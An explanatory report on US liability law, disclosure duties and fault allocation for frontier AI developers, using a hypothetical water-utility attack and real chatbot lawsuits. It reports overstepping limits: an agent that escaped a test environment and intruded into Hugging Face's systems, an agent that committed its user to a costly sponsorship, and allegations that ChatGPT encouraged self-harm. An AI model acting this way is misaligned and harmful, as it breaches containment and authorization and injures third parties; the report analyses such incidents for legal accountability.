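# Liability structures and public transparency agreements for frontier AI developers

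## How do liability and public disclosure depend on each other?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Liability rules and transparency commitments both aim to hold these companies accountable for the risks their models create. Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm. Transparency commitments require a developer to disclose how it tests its models and what it does about the dangers it finds.

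Liability and disclosure requirements both already exist in partial form in the United States. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability, which lets injured people sue for damages, the country's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI. The frontier AI statutes that California and New York enacted in 2025 mainly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Lawsuits work badly when only the company knows the facts, and a promise to disclose means little if breaking it has no consequences. But a company that expects lawsuits also has a reason to put less in writing.

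### From the developer to the injured bystander

A developer often sells access to its model to a deployer, a business that puts the model into its own product or service, such as a bank's help desk. The deployer's customers are the users. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker's summary of the legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026, describes a more detailed chain that runs from data providers through model developers, application developers and hosting companies to users, and then to third parties whom the system affects.

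Contracts govern most dealings inside the chain. A developer and a deployer can agree in advance which of them bears a loss, and one may promise to cover the other's losses or legal costs (an indemnity). An injured bystander, who has signed no contract, relies on a separate duty. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

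In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to its model online, and a software company uses the model to build an assistant for maintenance engineers. An intruder uses a stolen account to have the assistant write commands for the pump controllers of a town's water utility. The commands burn out the pumps and send too much chlorine into the supply. A resident who drinks the water is hospitalized, the utility has to buy new equipment, and a bakery loses two weeks of sales.

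The developer may have released the model with weak safeguards, the software company may have ignored signs of a stolen account, and the utility may have left its controllers open to the internet. Beatriz Botero Arcila, in a report for Mozilla quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI liability along value chain* (2025), observes that with so many actors it is often difficult to find the cause of an accident, or the several mistakes behind it, and that the opacity of AI systems makes this harder. The British taskforce included this opacity in its definition of AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* lists the features the taskforce had in mind: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and a user's limited control over the result.

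### What the injured person has to prove

Tort law is mostly state law in the United States, and judges made much of it case by case. A common claim is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal collision while looking at a phone. To win damages, a claimant must prove four things:

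- **Duty.** The motorist owed other people on the road reasonable care.
- **Breach.** Looking at the phone fell short of that care.
- **Causation.** The collision would not have happened otherwise, and it was a foreseeable result.
- **Damage.** Someone suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

To decide breach in the water case, a court would ask what a reasonable company would have done, which may be more than its competitors do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. The resident's poisoning and the utility's ruined pumps plainly count as damage. The bakery has a weaker claim because courts have been reluctant to compensate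 purely economic loss in negligence.

In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that a claimant must also prove that the defendant's carelessness itself caused the injury. Proving separately that the defendant was careless and that the defendant caused the injury is not enough. If the developer skipped a test of the model's hacking ability, the resident must show that running the test and acting on the result would probably have prevented the poisoning.

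Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm their activities cause, however careful they were. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbor whose dynamite sends rubble into you and a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand. American law reserves this rule for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully.

Product liability covers makers and sellers of defective goods. In 1944 the California Supreme Court ruled for a waitress whose hand was injured when a Coca-Cola bottle burst. In a separate opinion that Ramakrishnan quotes, Justice Roger Traynor argued that an injured person "can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process" in the way the manufacturer is. Under the modern strict form of product liability, the claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and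 that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. State courts have not clearly resolved whether software counts as a product, and Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

### Payment after harm and rules before it

Liability has two main purposes. It compensates the victim, and it deters, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. (Courts can also punish especially bad conduct with punitive damages, which come on top of compensation.)

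Liability deters developers less when victims are less likely to prove their case. Consider a $2 million safeguard that cuts the probability of an attack like the one on the water utility from 2% to 1%, where the attack would do $400 million of damage. If the developer must always pay for the damage, the safeguard saves it $4 million in expected damages (1% of $400 million), which is more than the safeguard costs. If victims can prove their case only one time in four, the expected saving falls to $1 million, and a developer that considers only its own costs will skip the safeguard, although society would still gain from it.

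Under advance regulation, a legislature or agency tells companies what precautions to take and can penalize them even if no one has been harmed. This requires officials to know which precautions to demand. Tort law, by contrast, applies to a new technology without a new statute and leaves the choice of precautions to the company that knows the technology best, but it provides a remedy only after someone has been harmed. Victims may also go uncompensated if the damage exceeds the developer's assets. A duty to disclose is a light form of advance regulation that leaves the developer free to decide how to build its model and gives other people the means to judge that decision.

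### Who makes the promise, and who receives the information

The weakest commitment is a company's own policy, because the company can rewrite it. Several leading developers publish such policies, called safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

A transparency agreement is usually a joint pledge, in which several developers make the same promises together or alongside governments. The leading example is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 AI companies signed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, places them among the two least demanding for developers. Shared promises make companies easier to compare, but a joint pledge does not by itself give anyone a right to damages.

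A contract can create a duty to disclose. If the software company in the water case had contracted for the developer's test results, it could have sued when the developer failed to provide them. The poisoned resident ordinarily could not enforce that duty, because they were not a party to the contract.

A statutory duty binds a developer whether or not it agreed to it. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models (quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, 2025). A developer that publishes a framework but does not follow it therefore breaks the law.

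How much disclosure helps an injured person also depends on who can read it. Under SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), a developer publishes its framework on its website but sends its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. Officials can receive details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and CSIS notes that developers often redact the safety documents they publish. But an injured person gains little from a report that stays in a government file. Kierans and colleagues make this point about the European Union's AI Act, which gives the AI Office access to developers' internal documentation but gives claimants none.

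The US government has so far leaned toward having developers disclose to it privately rather than to the public. By mid-2026, CSIS reports, five developers had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, and a June executive order set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), an appeal from AI policy advocates, urged President Trump to publish the framework behind that scheme. Publication would have told the public the terms on which companies show their models to the government, but not what the tests found.

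### What each side would need to know

The table sets out the water case as the parties' lawyers might see it.

| Party | What it would try to show | Records it would want |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned resident | The developer or the software company was careless, and this led to the poisoning | Tests of the model's hacking ability before release, staff warnings, logs of the intruder's session |
| Water utility | The same for its pumps, and that its own security was adequate | The same logs, plus its own network records |
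| Software company (deployer) | It followed the developer's advice and watched its accounts properly | The developer's warnings and usage rules, its own account records |
| Developer | It tested and safeguarded the model with care, or the intruder would have succeeded without it | Its own test reports, other developers' practices, evidence of the intruder's other tools |
| State officials | The developer did, or did not, follow its published framework | Internal risk assessments and decisions on release |

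Most of the evidence the resident needs belongs to the developer. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but a claimant must first explain why they matter. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how the claimant cannot justify a request without inside information, which the company need not provide until the request is justified. Even a successful request may not be enough, because the company also has the experts, computing power and software tools needed to interpret its models, data, documents and logs.

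In 24 proceedings where a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence, courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. A New Jersey court granted access in *State v. Pickett* after the defense drew on what had emerged about a similar program called FST. Another court had earlier ordered the release of FST's code, and an audit had found an undocumented design choice that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Disclosure in the earlier case thus helped the defense in *Pickett* argue for access. Because these disputes concerned forensic evidence, the figures can't be used to predict how an injured person would fare against a frontier developer. When a model has behaved egregiously, Ramakrishnan expects an injured claimant to find enough evidence to reach a jury, though at a cost that lowers the value of any settlement and may deter some people from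 suing.

Botero Arcila's report, as Mozilla (2025) summarizes it, proposes combining liability with disclosure. Every company in the AI value chain would share responsibility where a claimant can show fault, and the law would give claimants better access to evidence and ease or shift the burden of proof.

Disclosure also depends on liability. California's legislature wrote in SB 53, the text of which is provided in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that it intended to create more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Publication alone does not make a company careful or truthful. A fine can punish a company for a false or missing document, and a lawsuit can compare its published account with its internal one. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, the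 complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and pointed to its published safety scorecard. A trial would let a jury hear evidence on both accounts.

### The reason to write less

The same exchange shows why careful records can be dangerous for a company. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study of AI systems and culpability, notes that courts in product cases have long admitted internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what a manufacturer knew or could have foreseen. According to Ramakrishnan, this gives a developer concerned only with its own liability a reason not to run a test, or to stop investigating once the first results look bad. A test that reveals a hazard may give a claimant proof of causation they would otherwise lack. It also shows that the company knew about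 the hazard, which can expose it to punitive damages.

How a developer releases a model can also affect what victims can prove. A developer that provides its model through its own servers can log what users do. If it lets anyone download the model instead, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used, even though open release may carry the greater risk of misuse.

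Makers of cars and chemicals face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds the weaker oversight of AI especially troubling because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. He argues from incentives and from older litigation over toxic substances, and does not measure how much AI companies withhold.

Kierans and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability because it lets the company prove it took care. They draw partly on research into nuclear security, in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce liability. The two positions are partly compatible, because the effect of a record depends on how the company responded to the hazard. A memo that records a hazard and its repair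 helps the defense, but one that records a hazard and a decision to release anyway may be the most damaging document in the case. Liability therefore favors records of problems a company has solved, while outsiders most need to know about the unsolved ones.

A developer that doesn't test its model also takes a legal risk, since a jury may find that a reasonable developer would have run the test. Legislatures could increase that risk. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. He doubts that this would be enough, because any exposure to lawsuits gives developers some reason not to look for harms. He would have the law require developers to investigate their models' risks, and let independent parties check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

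## When would an American court hold a frontier developer liable?

Negligence is the claim most likely to make a frontier developer liable in an American court, and it is strongest when the developer skipped a precaution that its competitors take and someone suffered a foreseeable physical injury as a result. A claim is weaker if the victim lost only money or if a criminal used the model to do the damage. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) concluded in a RAND primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, that careless developers already face considerable liability risk, but that nobody could be sure how courts would apply several central doctrines to AI. Most of that uncertainty remains, although lawsuits over chatbots have since produced some early rulings and a group of settlements. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that was being tested broke into another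 company's systems.

### Proving carelessness

When a model injures someone or damages property, the developer's duty of care is usually clear, and breach is harder to prove. A claimant can argue directly that a precaution was a small burden compared with the danger, as in the tugboat case, but courts often find two other kinds of evidence more persuasive.

Industry custom is one kind of evidence about whether a developer took reasonable care. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, a developer that skips the tests gives the claimant strong evidence of negligence. A developer can still defend an unusual approach by showing that it was comparably rigorous. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey list other practices that could count similarly, such as monitoring hosted models for dangerous use and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)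 from theft. They also point out that careful developers can raise the standard for others by publicizing their methods and having industry bodies adopt them.

Violating a safety statute can also help establish negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts often treat a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute aims to protect victims from the sort of harm that occurred. Suppose a developer covered by California's SB 53 ignores its own published framework and a mass poisoning follows. The victims could argue that the developer broke a law meant to prevent such events. The family of a single user who died after talking to a chatbot would find that argument harder to make, because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks. Unless the legislature has said otherwise, courts usually treat compliance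 with a statute as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan proposes another route for claimants who lack access to the developer's internal records. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents that rarely happen without it, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). He would extend this to models that clearly malfunction. If a chatbot urged a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer that the developer had been careless, without expert testimony about how it trained the model. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. Either version would spare claimants much of the cost of obtaining internal records, though they would still have to prove causation and injury.

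### Foreseeability and the criminal user

A negligent defendant usually pays only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will write, or which steps an AI agent will take to finish a task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that this strains the ordinary test of foreseeability, but notes other scholars' reply that a court can assess foreseeability at a more general level. The developer in the water case could have predicted that someone would try to use a model with hacking ability against a utility, even if it could not have predicted the particular commands that burned out the pumps. Yao accepts that this is enough to establish some duty of care, though it does not settle how to divide the fault.

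A California statute, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system acted autonomously.

When the user is a criminal, the developer will also argue that the intruder, not the model, caused the poisoning. Most American courts will nevertheless hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn that "foreseeability" is a pliable concept. Some courts require the crime to be especially foreseeable, and others reject such claims on policy grounds even when the crime was foreseeable, as some have done in suits against gun manufacturers. Courts in different states could therefore reach different results on the same AI-enabled attack.

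According to the primer, public debate about misuse and the precautions that leading developers take against it tend to show that misuse is foreseeable, which helps claimants. A claimant would naturally cite a published safety framework that names cyberattacks as a severe risk. The developer could respond that no attack of that kind had ever happened, and the primer treats this as a point in the developer's favor.

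Two sets of lawsuits over shootings raise this problem. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families of the dead and injured had filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the company was negligent and that its version of ChatGPT was dangerously defective. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities. If they can prove this, the flag would be much stronger evidence of foreseeability than a general warning about misuse. They must still persuade the court that OpenAI owed strangers a duty to act on what it knew.

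The other suit concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These cases resemble catastrophic misuse more closely than most chatbot suits do, because the victims had no dealings with OpenAI.

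### Defective designs and missing warnings

A product liability claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Courts use two main tests for a defective design, and states differ on which they prefer. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The poisoned resident might point to a version of the model that refused to write commands overriding a controller's safety limits. Under the consumer expectations test, the claimant must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits a parent whose child used a chatbot better than it suits the resident, who had never heard of the maintenance assistant. Ramakrishnan worries that the law's focus on consumers could lead juries to give too little weight to everyone else a model affects.

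A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. In the water case, the developer might have failed to tell the software company that intruders could use the model to attack industrial equipment. The resident would have to show that a warning would have changed what the software company did, since a warning to the intruder would have been useless.

All of this depends on whether a model is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is one. Courts had most often held that it is not, unless it was part of a physical object. The most important ruling since then came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful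 death and unfair trade practices, and the defendants included the app's maker and Google.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that, under her distinction, a claimant can sue over how a chatbot works, including its default settings and missing safeguards, but not over the ideas it expresses.

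The ruling has limited force as precedent. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law could provide a remedy. Conway was also a federal trial judge applying state law, and her view does not bind the state courts, which have final authority over that law. The case never reached a jury or an appeal. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

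A California judge overseeing lawsuits about social media, by contrast, held that the platforms were not products under product liability law, but she let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. Under a similar ruling, a claimant could still sue an AI developer but would have to show that the developer had been careless.

Even in a state that treats models as products, product liability would not cover some of the most dangerous situations, because it applies only to goods that a business sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan notes that it would therefore not cover models used only inside the company, models stolen from its servers, or many models released for free download. State rules can narrow it further. An analysis on Mondaq of how AI companies can defend against such claims cites a federal court in New York that dismissed gambling addiction suits against the betting company DraftKings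 because New York product liability law requires a physical injury.

### Defenses based on speech

Developers have two defenses that carmakers rarely need. The First Amendment limits courts' power to award damages for speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. Section 230 does not clearly cover a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot generates them itself.

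In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The judge in the California social media litigation found that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claim before her. According to the Mondaq analysis, such rulings have narrowed the immunity defenses without eliminating them, and companies can still contest duty, injury and causation. OpenAI also raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

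The defense would probably matter more in some catastrophes than in others. A command that an AI agent sends to a pump controller expresses no idea. A chatbot's explanation of how to culture a dangerous microbe looks more like a textbook passage, so a developer would have a stronger argument that damages would punish speech. A claimant might respond, following *Garcia*, that the complaint is about the safeguards that should have stopped the answer rather than the answer itself.

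### Abnormally dangerous activities

A claimant relying on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would have to persuade the court that frontier development belongs in the same small class as blasting. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is in the community.

Frontier development has some of these features. Only a few companies do it, and the worst possible harms are very large. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as quite hesitant to add to the list, and the models' broad usefulness counts against strict liability. Courts also typically decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That would help a developer that let the public download a model. It might help less if the model ran on the developer's servers, where the developer could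 cut off a user at any time. Several scholars want courts or legislatures to extend strict liability to AI, but a claimant today could not count on it.

### *Raine* and the other chatbot cases

OpenAI now faces many more cases than Character.AI settled. Adam Raine's family sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes their allegation that ChatGPT became the boy's "confidant and therapist." The family says that OpenAI could have detected the dangerous conversations, stopped them and sent them to a human reviewer, and that it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If true, this would help them under the risk-utility test, because OpenAI would already have built the safer design for another purpose.

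In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge can handle the questions they share. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as "learning whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible."

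Some claims involve harm to people who were not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in California, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal case. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause that case because of the one in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled on the overlap between the lawsuits, not on whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

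State officials have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, eight more states followed on October 14, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a further suit. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they rely largely on consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a claim that governments use against activities that unreasonably endanger the public, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Public officials do not have to bring such claims on behalf of a particular injured person, so courts may examine OpenAI's statements about safety even if the families struggle to prove what caused a particular death.

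These cases make it harder for a developer to argue that tort law does not apply to chatbots, but they offer much less guidance on who would pay after a catastrophe. The victim in a typical chatbot case was a customer whose conversations with the model were saved in writing, whereas investigators of a large cyberattack may not know which model the attackers used, or whether they used one. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. An attack with victims in many states could lead to many suits under different rules, because the applicable law depends partly on where the harm occurred.

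The law will also be slow to become clear. Most viable tort claims settle, as *Garcia* did, and a settlement leaves no ruling for later courts to follow. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, has started a project on AI. Courts often cite the institute's summaries of the law but would be free to ignore this one. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan among the project's reporters, the scholars who draft the text.

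### When a victim loses only money

Courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss, which weakens the bakery's claim in the water case. They are reluctant partly because such liability would have no obvious limit. A driver who carelessly blocked a bridge could owe damages to every business that lost a day's trade.

AI agents can cause financial loss without damaging anything. Yao recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He might have a contract claim against whoever supplied the agent, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to an ordinary negligence claim.

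Ramakrishnan calls the wider difficulty a "remedial black hole." If a human sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer can sue the agent for fraud and often the employer too. If a model does the same thing, the customer cannot sue the model, and the developer may have owed the customer no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. Emotional injury raises the same problem. He proposes giving developers a duty to take care that their models do not do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Courts would have to adopt this duty before a victim could rely on it.

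### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment by exploiting a software vulnerability and reached the internet. It then spent several days intruding into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These facts come from a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states sent to OpenAI in August. Legal scholars had described a similar hypothetical case two years earlier (van der Merwe et al., 2024). In it, a model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The scholars thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

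Hugging Face would have a simpler negligence claim than the poisoned resident in several respects. No outside criminal helped cause the damage. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the incident, so Hugging Face would not have to work out whose model was responsible. If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from defending itself merely by saying that the agent acted on its own. Hugging Face could also cite the 2024 article as evidence that specialists had foreseen an escape from a test.

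The plaintiff would still have to prove that better containment or closer monitoring was reasonable and would have prevented the intrusion. Other developers' testing practices and the time OpenAI took to notice the intrusion would be relevant evidence. If a court accepted Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the intrusion alone might be enough to let a jury decide whether OpenAI was careless.

The type of loss could be the greatest obstacle. A company that suffers an intrusion pays people to investigate, rebuild its systems and reassure its customers. If a court treated altered systems or data as damaged property, the ordinary duty of care would apply. If it treated the costs as purely economic, Hugging Face would need to fit one of the narrow exceptions. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would help, since unauthorized entry into a computer system is a crime when a person does it.

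Product liability probably would not help Hugging Face, because the agent caused the damage during OpenAI's own test, not through a sale. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits slightly better here than for a released model, since OpenAI had not handed the agent over to anyone. But the more convincingly Hugging Face argued that ordinary containment would have stopped the agent, the weaker its case would be that the activity stays dangerous despite reasonable care.

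Another theory, vicarious liability, would compare the agent to an employee. Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took care. A court that applied this theory would not need to decide whether OpenAI had been careless, but it would have to treat software as capable of committing a wrong. Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual difficulties in that.

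A public interest law group filed the first reported suit over the break-in, suing OpenAI in California state court on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The group also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Law360). Proof of that would help Hugging Face in any later claim of its own. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Because Hugging Face is not the plaintiff, the court could rule on such an order without deciding what OpenAI owes Hugging Face.

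State governments are also pursuing the incident. In August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena over what the office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that all eight of the state suits filed in October raise concerns about rogue agents, and Iowa's includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count could bring a developer's conduct during testing before a court even if no injured company sues.

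## How is responsibility divided among developer, deployer and user?

OpenAI trained, ran and supervised the agent that broke into Hugging Face, so it can blame almost no one else. More often, a court will find several parties at fault and must decide how much each one pays. State laws differ widely on how to divide the loss, and the contract between developer and deployer can then shift it from one to the other.

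### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the attack on the water utility does $100 million of damage. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer (the software company) and 20% on the user, a maintenance contractor who was careless with the password that the intruder stole. The contractor is insolvent. The intruder has vanished, and the jury leaves him out of its percentages.

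Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The developer pays $50 million, the deployer pays $30 million, and the victims never collect the contractor's $20 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $100 million from either company. The company that pays can then demand partial repayment from the other, which lawyers call contribution. The usual justification, given in Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, is that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is more unfair than burdening a slightly responsible defendant who has the money.

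The developer and the deployer still have to decide who covers the contractor's $20 million share. *Comparative Negligence and High/Low Agreements* (Pandya, 2025) explains how the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model statute, divides an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The developer has 50 of the remaining 80 points of fault, so it covers $12.5 million of the contractor's share and the deployer covers $7.5 million. Without such a rule, a developer that paid all the damages and recovered only the deployer's 30% would bear $70 million.

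| Rule | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Joint and several, missing share spread by fault | $62.5 million | $37.5 million | $0 |
| Joint and several, developer pays first and recovers only the deployer's 30% | $70 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Joint and several, no contribution, victims collect from the developer | $100 million | $0 | $0 |

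Many states have cut back joint and several liability, according to Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, often by confining it to certain damages or to defendants above some threshold of fault. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart that the firm last updated in June 2026, counts seven states with the full rule, 14 with several-only liability and 29 in between. (The chart's own entry for Oklahoma contradicts the count.)

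States with rules in between can produce odd results. South Carolina applies joint and several liability to a defendant with at least 50% of the fault, so the developer in the example could owe everything. If the jury had put the developer's share at 49%, the victims would have lost about $20 million. New Jersey's threshold is 60%, so both companies would pay only their own shares. California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and ruined pumps, but not for pain and suffering. If pain and suffering made up $40 million of the total, the victims would lose the contractor's 20% of it, or $8 million.

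The chart's labels can be misleading. It lists Connecticut as a several-only state, but Pandya notes that the state reallocates an insolvent defendant's share among the remaining defendants. Alabama has full joint and several liability and generally refuses contribution among defendants, so the company the victims choose to collect from may bear the entire loss.

In California, a settlement can also shift liability to the remaining defendants. A defendant that settles in good faith is protected from their contribution claims, and they get credit only for the amount it paid. If a $100 million loss were entirely economic and the deployer settled early for $10 million, the developer could owe the remaining $90 million. A deployer with modest assets therefore has a strong reason to settle first.

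These figures leave out the intruder, but a developer would want him included. Under several-only liability, every percentage point of fault that a jury assigns to a criminal reduces what the developer owes. Florida, where the widow of the Florida State University victim is suing OpenAI, abolished joint and several liability in 2006. A defendant there can blame someone outside the lawsuit, but Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer explain that it must identify that person and prove their fault, which is difficult with an anonymous hacker. Florida's rule also has an exception for intentional torts, and the widow would presumably argue that this exception stops OpenAI from shifting blame to the gunman.

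### What the contracts say

Deployers of frontier models usually accept the developer's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement are similar in outline. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found that OpenAI's next version, dated January 2026, kept the same cap on damages.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
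| Cap on damages | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Warranty | "As is," with no promise of accuracy | Service will match its documentation in all material respects, otherwise "as is" |
| Developer indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies developer for | Claims related to its data, or to prohibited use by it or its users | Claims related to its applications, its content, or use that breaches the agreement |
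| Customer's duties | Check that outputs suit the purpose, warn users to verify facts, answer for all activity on its account | Take sole responsibility for using outputs, answer for all activity on its account |

Both companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The caps protect the customer as well as the developer, but neither company caps its indemnities. In a case like the water attack, the indemnities mostly protect the developer, because the customer has promised to cover some of the claims that will arise, while the developer has promised to cover copyright and patent claims, which will not.

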